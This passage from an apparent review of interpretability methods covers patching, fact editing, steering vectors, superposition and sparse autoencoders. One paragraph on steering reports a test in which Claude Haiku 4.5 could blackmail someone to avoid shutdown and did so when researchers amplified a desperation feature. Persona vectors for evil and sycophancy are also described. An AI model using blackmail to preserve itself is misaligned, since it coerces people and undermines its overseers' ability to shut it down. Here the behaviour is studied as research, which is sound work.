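This test shows that the original attention is not arbitrary, since it picks out words that are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for the task without being the reason for this network's prediction. Jain and Wallace have the stronger case on whether attention is faithful, and the trained adversaries support it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true explanation. They defended it mainly as a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to people.

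*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should prefer attention to saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022) challenged even the weaker defence in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, which tested whether attention maps improve people's trust in and reliance on a model. They concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on tasks where it correlates well with measures of importance. In 2023, *Explainability for Large Language Models* still expected the debate to continue for some time, but by 2026 Barez and colleagues covered it as part of the field's history. Researchers still use attention patterns to see where a head copies from, as with induction heads, and combine them with other evidence about what it copies and whether that matters.

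### Attribution to internal components

Gradient methods have returned with a different target. Researchers now often use them to score attention heads and neurons instead of pixels or words. The direct test is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Doing this for every component requires a separate run for each, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

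estimated effect = (activation on other input − original activation) × gradient

This estimate has the same weakness as the gradient in the two-input example. Changing x₁ from 2 to 0 lowers F by 1, but the formula gives a change of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. They tested it on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the change raised the correlation with actual patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Because the method treats attention weights as constants, it tracks what a head copies but not why the head attended where it did.

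Such comparisons with patching provide a check that the early saliency maps lacked. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms such as completeness because they could not tell experimentally whether a strange map came from a flaw in the method or in the network. But in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any method satisfying completeness and linearity, another of those axioms, is in some cases no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves on similar inputs.

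Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, cite this theorem in support of learning the scores directly. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components alone and moves the others towards their activations on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the original answer. After one step of the simplest form of training, the expected scores match a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves on them. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. Arora and colleagues note that this benchmark mostly rewards performance with large sets of components, and that a random ranking earns about 0.25. So they also measured how often the model still preferred the right answer with only a small share of its components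 intact, and their method did well on that too.

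## Changing the internals and watching the behaviour

Attribution patching estimates how the output would change if someone replaced an activation. Researchers can also replace the activation, run the rest of the network as usual and observe the output. This supports a stronger claim than a recording or a probe does. A unit may track whether the subject is plural only because it depends on the same words as the units that determine the verb, and recordings can't rule this out. But if researchers change only that unit and keep the input and weights fixed, any change in the verb must result from their intervention. The experiment shows the effect of that particular change but doesn't settle what the unit normally does, and most disputes about these methods stem from that question.

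### Lesions

The oldest interventions are lesions, in which researchers damage part of a network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk, the 1987 pronunciation network, by adding a random number to every weight. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Larger numbers lowered accuracy gradually, and retraining restored it much faster than the original training had raised it from the same level. They estimated from the damage the network tolerated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, or 80,000 bits for the whole network, while a pronouncing dictionary of 20,012 words needed nearly two million. The gradual decline fits a distributed representation, but damaging every weight at once can't show what any one part does.

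Hinton and Shallice (1991) used more selective lesions to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients misread words as others with related meanings ("river" as "ocean") and also as words that look similar ("scandal" as "sandals"). It is not obvious why one injury should cause both kinds of error. Hinton and Shallice's network, which Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe in detail in *Deep dyslexia*, had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for aspects of meaning, such as "has legs". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units over several steps, pulling a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. After training the network on 40 short words, Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights.

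If the network reads "cat" as "cot", the error is visual; "dog" is an error of meaning, and "rat" is both. Lesions almost anywhere in the network produced all three kinds more often than random answers would. Damage near the letters caused more visual errors and damage near the meanings caused more errors of meaning, but even damage confined to the clean-up system caused some visual errors, so both kinds can come from damage to a single part. The lesions also left information that the network could no longer turn into an answer. When Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network gave no clear answer 60% of the time, but in 92% of those cases its activations were still closest to the right category of word.

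After damage to the connections in the opposite direction, the network still got 75% of food words right, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this in a patient might have proposed a separate store for food words. However, the effect did not appear when Hinton and Shallice made the same lesion in a second network trained from different random weights. The effect of a lesion in a single network can therefore be an accident of its training, and developers usually train a large language model from only one random start.

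Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They measured how selective each unit in an image network was for its favourite class:

selectivity = (mean for favourite class − mean for other classes) ÷ (sum of the two means)

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (2018) tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network. It measured a unit's selectivity as the difference between its average activation on its preferred class and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The experiment then held each unit at zero and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network for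 handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm.

This was a useful corrective to the search for cat and face detectors, but it doesn't show that selectivity is useless. If several units detect dogs, removing one may do no harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that when Amjad and colleagues removed many units together, selectivity appeared to help. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another limit. A trained network has come to rely on the units it has, so removing one can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters early in training, which ablating finished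 networks could not have revealed.

### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a component matters but not what information it carries. Activation patching is more informative because it replaces an activation with one from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

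*PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In the first run, called the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and stores all the activations. The second run, often called the corrupted run, uses the Colosseum prompt, which the model completes with "Rome". In the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the stored activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute from this mixture. If the model now favours "Paris", the stored activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position.

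The usual measure is the fraction of the difference that the patch recovers:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose a researcher measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before softmax. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run, the recovered fraction is (1.2 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.6. Measuring probability instead can give a different fraction. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible words, the same differences would give "Paris" probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.77, and a recovered fraction of 0.77. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices can lead to different interpretations. Barez and colleagues add that the fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it is hard to interpret when the clean and corrupted results are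 nearly equal.

Patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here ask for a place, so a component that recognises the request for a place will have nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it will do nothing, even if the model needs it to answer. A patch to the residual stream after the last layer, at the last position, always recovers the answer completely, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone, so the interesting results come from earlier layers and positions.

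### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing, a version of patching, to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", then restored activations from a run without noise to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle".

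The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

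To test this, they tried to rewrite single facts by changing one MLP layer, a method they called ROME. They treated the layer's output matrix W as a memory that converts a key into a value. The key k* is the layer's neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. They searched for a value v* that, as the layer's output, would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. They then changed W so that k* produces v*. In a simplified form, the update is

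new W = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ ÷ (k* · k*)

The output for any other key k changes by (v* − Wk*) times (k* · k) ÷ (k* · k*). If a subject's key is at right angles to the Space Needle's key, the subject's output stays the same. If the fraction is 0.5, the subject's output changes half as much as the Space Needle's. The full formula also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit interference with the layer's other memories.

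Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts. A good edit should also work when someone rewords the prompt, but should leave similar subjects alone. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, with reworded prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
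| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. The edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names when asked about Seattle. ROME therefore changes how the model responds to a name, but not everything it can say about the fact.

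### Does a fact's location show where to edit it?

ROME worked best at about the layers that causal tracing had highlighted, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of where facts are stored. But they had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, got right.

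If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was −0.13, and at most other layers it was about zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and restoring them under the same noise that tracing uses. Tracing was most useful for restoring facts, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

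A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average success score at layer 6 was 99%, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain all of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing could still correctly show where a fact normally passes through the model, but a successful edit would not be evidence for this, because an edit can force a different answer from other layers too.

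Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reported a more positive result. They edited only the components that look up a fact, which they identified by studying how the model recalls facts. These edits held up better than edits to components chosen in other ways when the question came in a different format, and they were harder to undo by retraining the model on the removed facts. The location of an edit may therefore matter more for how thoroughly it changes an answer than for whether it changes the answer at all.

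*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the link between tracing and editing success depends on the model. In one of them, LLaDA, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98. Like the match that Meng and colleagues found, this correlation is across groups of layers, so it doesn't show that tracing an individual fact would help anyone edit it.

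### Steering vectors

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. The usual steering vector is a difference of means, like the direction of the test-awareness probes:

v = mean activation on examples with the trait − mean activation on examples without it

new h = h + αv

α sets the strength. If the two means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), v is (3, 0). As with those probes, any other difference between the groups ends up in the vector too, so if all the rude examples are short, the rudeness vector will partly represent shortness.

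Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated building such vectors for character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful, and 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. Two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model scored each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The persona vector is the average activation over answers that showed the trait minus the average over answers that did not.

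Adding a vector made its trait stronger. Even without steering, the strength of the vector at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. This mostly reflected differences between kinds of prompt, such as those that encouraged the trait and those that discouraged it. The correlations were weaker among prompts of the same kind. When Chen and colleagues trained the models further on flawed data, movement along a vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in the trait. Subtracting the vector afterwards suppressed the trait but could also make the model less capable. Adding it during training worked better, apparently because training then pushed the weights less in that direction.

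These results show that a direction can produce a trait, but not that the trait is located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a reason for caution. It starts from earlier work that used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and steered them to make the model's answers more truthful. With difference-of-means vectors, steering these heads worked much better than steering random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in them.

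Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads, but so did the best edits at 16 random heads. Among 24 single heads picked at random, five worked equally well, and the probes had not done well on any of them. The chosen heads probably did better earlier because of the vectors, since the probes and the vectors relied on the same differences in activation. An optimised edit can produce a behaviour at a place that had little to do with it before.

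Features that seem to represent the same thing can have different effects. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that a model activates when someone asks for the colour of grass. Each is a direction that a second network found in the activations. Both respond to the word "green" and directly raise the scores of words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second mainly feeds later features for the hexadecimal codes programmers use for colours. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

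Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections predict which feature will steer the model's answer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking averages 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes barely helped (0.446). Adding its later connections instead lowered the score to 0.381, and all three together gave 0.355. The test covered only ten groups and the ranking was still poor, but the comparison suggests that top-activating examples are a weak guide to a feature's effects.

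The same distinction mattered in a test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown, which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation and not just describing it. It was also the only one that made the model blackmail someone when the researchers strengthened it.

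### From an effect to a function

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, even if only zero, and the choice of value can decide the experiment's outcome. Suppose a component outputs 9 for plural subjects and 7 for singular ones, and the next layer subtracts 8 and chooses a plural verb if the result is positive. For a plural subject the result is 1. Replacing the component's output with zero makes the result −8, replacing it with the average, 8, makes it 0, and replacing it with the output from a singular sentence, 7, makes it −1. The effect of using zero looks enormous, but most of it arises because the next layer is set up for inputs near 8, and has nothing to do with plurals.

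Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation hurt the network's performance more than holding them at zero. This is probably because the units used ReLU and so often output zero anyway, whereas a constant middling activation on every image would be unusual.

Activations outside the normal range are a problem for patching too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* gives tentative evidence that some corruption methods make models behave abnormally, and recommends swapping in other tokens, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The noise in causal tracing produces embeddings that correspond to no word. A component that restores the answer under this noise may matter less when the model reads ordinary text. The checklist for reviewing patching studies in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes confirming that the corrupted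 inputs resemble normal ones and repeating the analysis with other measures, corruptions and prompts.

A small effect can be just as misleading as a large one. If two active inputs feed an OR unit, removing only one changes nothing, although removing both turns the unit off. With an AND unit, removing either one turns it off, so each seems to account for the whole output. Transformers also have components that become more active only after an ablation. In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying an indirect object, backup heads take over when researchers disable the main ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer was ablated, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious reason to develop backups. An ablation that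 does little harm is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the component.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any ablation with the removal of the same number of random components, and checking its effect on unrelated behaviours. These controls would have exposed many weak claims, but the comparison with random components is not always enough. Editing the 16 truthfulness heads worked clearly better than editing random heads, and the advantage disappeared only when Wang and Veitch used the best edit they could find for the random heads.

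## Superposition theory and learned features

Most of the interventions in the previous section require a researcher to choose a property first. To build a steering vector for rudeness, for example, a researcher has to think of rudeness and collect examples of it. This wouldn't be necessary with a list of everything a layer represents, but the layer's neurons can't serve as that list because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is a proposed explanation for why they do, and sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to recover the list.

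### Adding patterns together

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described coarse coding, a scheme in which units have large, overlapping zones and the pattern of active units locates a feature. The scheme fails if several features fall in the same zone, because different combinations of features then produce the same pattern. Their rule of thumb was that a zone should be about as wide as the distance between features present at the same time. Coarse coding therefore needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present at once.

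Smolensky treated such codes as vectors, first in a chapter of the two-volume collection by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) and then in a 1990 paper. If each item is a direction in activation space, a network can represent two items at once by adding their vectors. Penn, in *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a lecture on the 1990 paper, says that a network can recover the items from the sum if the vectors are at right angles to one another, or at least if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Neither condition can hold when there are more vectors than dimensions. In a plane, for example, any third vector is a weighted sum of the first two, unless those two lie along the same line.

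The modern version of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, as Barez and colleagues define it, every feature has a fixed direction, and a layer's activations are approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. In the weak form, only some features are represented this way. Early support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The superposition hypothesis adds that the features far outnumber the dimensions, which Smolensky's conditions exclude.

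### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small trained network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them most of the time. The network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of x is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature back out. The bias b is a constant for each feature. Training minimises

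loss = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Suppose a network must represent two features in one dimension. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can give them the directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x is (0.8, 0), the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into zero, so the network reconstructs x exactly. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8 instead of 0, and errors like this are why a purely linear network never gains from storing extra features. Even with the ReLU, if both features are at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs zero for each.

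With five equally important features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, training arranges the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If all have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. When only feature 1 is on, with a strength of 1, the network computes:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
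|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After adding a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias removes the interference at features 2 and 5, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the directions longer. At a length of 1.20, the first two overlaps become 1.45 and 0.45, and a bias of −0.45 reduces them to exactly 1 and 0. However, feature 1 at half strength would come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias, which left a little interference.

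Sparsity matters because the scheme fails when certain pairs of features are on together. If features 1 and 3 are both on, each receives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Adding a bias of −0.31 leaves only feature 2 positive, so the network's output shows the absent feature and misses the two that are present. Two or more features are on in only about 2% of inputs if each is on 5% of the time, but in 81% of inputs if each is on half the time. When features were always on, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three.

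In a network with five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance, the less important features entered superposition first as sparsity rose, and the most important ones only later. The arrangement of features can change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

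Superposition also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, WᵀW has an entry of 0.31 between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to see such meaningless connections as a central problem in moving from explaining one output to describing how a network works in general.

The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the neurons of a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the network predicts that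 word perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two features, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is only 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition. In 2026, some researchers argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for language models too.

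### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, an algorithm might be able to recover the list from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on this problem since the 1990s under the name of sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder tackles it with a second network that has one wide hidden layer. For an activation vector x, it computes

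f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first line is the encoder, which uses the weights e_i and the bias c_i to calculate the strength f_i of each feature. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its strength and adds up the results. The loss penalises both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty on strength by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

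Suppose a layer has two units and three learned directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b set to zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed perfectly either as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the first reconstruction and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the one that uses a single feature.

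The best strength for that feature is slightly less than 2. At 1.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, for a total of 0.1975. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and two newer designs avoid it. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and penalises only the number of active features.

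### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers mainly studied one with 4,096.

An annotator scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The annotator saw examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The annotator was one of the researchers, and the sample was only 162 features and neurons. But features also did better in a larger automated test. Given a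 description of a feature, Claude could tell words the feature promotes from random ones 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

The autoencoders also found features that nobody would have thought to look for. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the one with 4,096 features had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. A probe could have found this distinction only if someone had already suspected it.

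Bricken and colleagues measured how much the features left out by running the transformer with reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. The features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. The largest autoencoder, with a weaker penalty, preserved 94.5%.

In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the same Anthropic group moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through it. Many features were dead, which meant that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

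| Features | Dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it activates on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

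*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature gives "a false sense of security", because most of the feature's activations are on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had asked another Claude model to rate about 1,000 activations, and it rated all the strong ones as fitting the description. Some weaker activations occurred on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. The two accounts are compatible because weak activations can far outnumber strong ones, so the name can correctly describe strong activations even if most activations have nothing to do with the bridge.

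In similar work at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is a large loss for a method meant to describe what the model is doing, and the missing part may include the features that matter most in a given case.

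Public releases since then have fewer features per layer but cover many more layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The set for the 27-billion-parameter model has about 82,000 features in each of 64 layers, or more than five million in all. Each autoencoder has 50 or 100 features active at a time. The widest autoencoders in the release have about 128,000 features.

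He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released a set of sparse autoencoders for smaller Qwen3 models. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The part of the activations that an autoencoder misses can therefore matter to the model more than its size suggests. Reconstructions did the least harm to predictions in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and then gradually less in deeper ones.

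### Autoencoders on random networks

Bricken and colleagues had also trained an autoencoder on a copy of their transformer with shuffled weights. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the rest made little sense. This suggested that the interpretable features came from what the transformer had learned and not just from patterns in text.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained top-k autoencoders on both versions, and used a language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder. In the main test, the language model received a feature's description and texts with certain tokens marked, and predicted whether the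 marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. The test could detect a failure, because scores were near chance when every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. Small models showed a clearer difference between trained and random weights, as Bricken and colleagues had found, but it narrowed as models grew.

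Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature for the word "span" is easy to describe and gets a high score, even though a random network can produce it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may simply preserve the sparse structure that language already has. Rosenberg found the same problem in 1987, when spelling statistics alone reproduced most of NETtalk's vowel map.

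The experiment is stronger evidence against the scores than against the method. Many features of trained models may still reflect learned computation, but an average interpretability score can't show that they do. Tests that change a feature and measure the effect on the output are better evidence, because a random network has no sensible output to affect.

### Splitting, absorption and instability

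Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has, and that number affects which features it learns. As with base64, a feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that small autoencoders summarise a finer set of true features, and that each size therefore gives a valid view at its own level of detail. But splitting can also replace a useful feature with less useful ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank", which might split into features for investment banks and river banks, or into several that respond to the word in any context.

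Absorption is a worse problem because it makes a feature unreliable without making it look wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to respond to words starting with S but does not respond to "short", because another feature responds to that word.

The sparsity penalty is lower under this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, both with a strength of 1. With two separate features, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Designs that penalise the number of active features also favour this arrangement, since one feature replaces two. Anyone who used the S feature as a detector would see it work on most words and have no warning of the exceptions. A linear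 probe can reveal them, but only if someone has thought to probe for that property.

Retraining an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start also changes its features, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. Bricken and colleagues had found better agreement in a different comparison, between autoencoders for two separately trained one-layer transformers. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

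Groups of related features may be more stable than individual features, just as NETtalk's clusters were more stable than its units. If so, it is safer to claim that a family of base64 features exists than to specify the exact boundary of any one feature.

### Comparisons with probes and prompts

By 2025, researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders did anything useful better than simpler methods. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested them on detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature did badly even on the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. Training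 the autoencoder on chats closed only about half of the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, including conditions that should favour autoencoders, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. Probes using autoencoder features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and autoencoders were not competitive. A difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and again beat autoencoders.

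These results are hard to dismiss because detecting and steering were two of the main uses that Anthropic proposed in 2023. They are not surprising, though, because a linear probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and its training labels specify what to look for. An autoencoder has to find a direction for harmful requests without such labels.

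Defenders of autoencoders reply that such tests start from a known concept, whereas autoencoders are meant to suggest concepts that nobody has named. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes and other supervised methods for known targets, and autoencoders for exploration. This division is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal by leaving known targets to other methods. The usefulness of autoencoders for exploration is also harder to test, because exploration has no agreed measure of success. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked at some exploratory uses, such as finding faulty labels and misleading correlations in datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods.

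### The uses that survived

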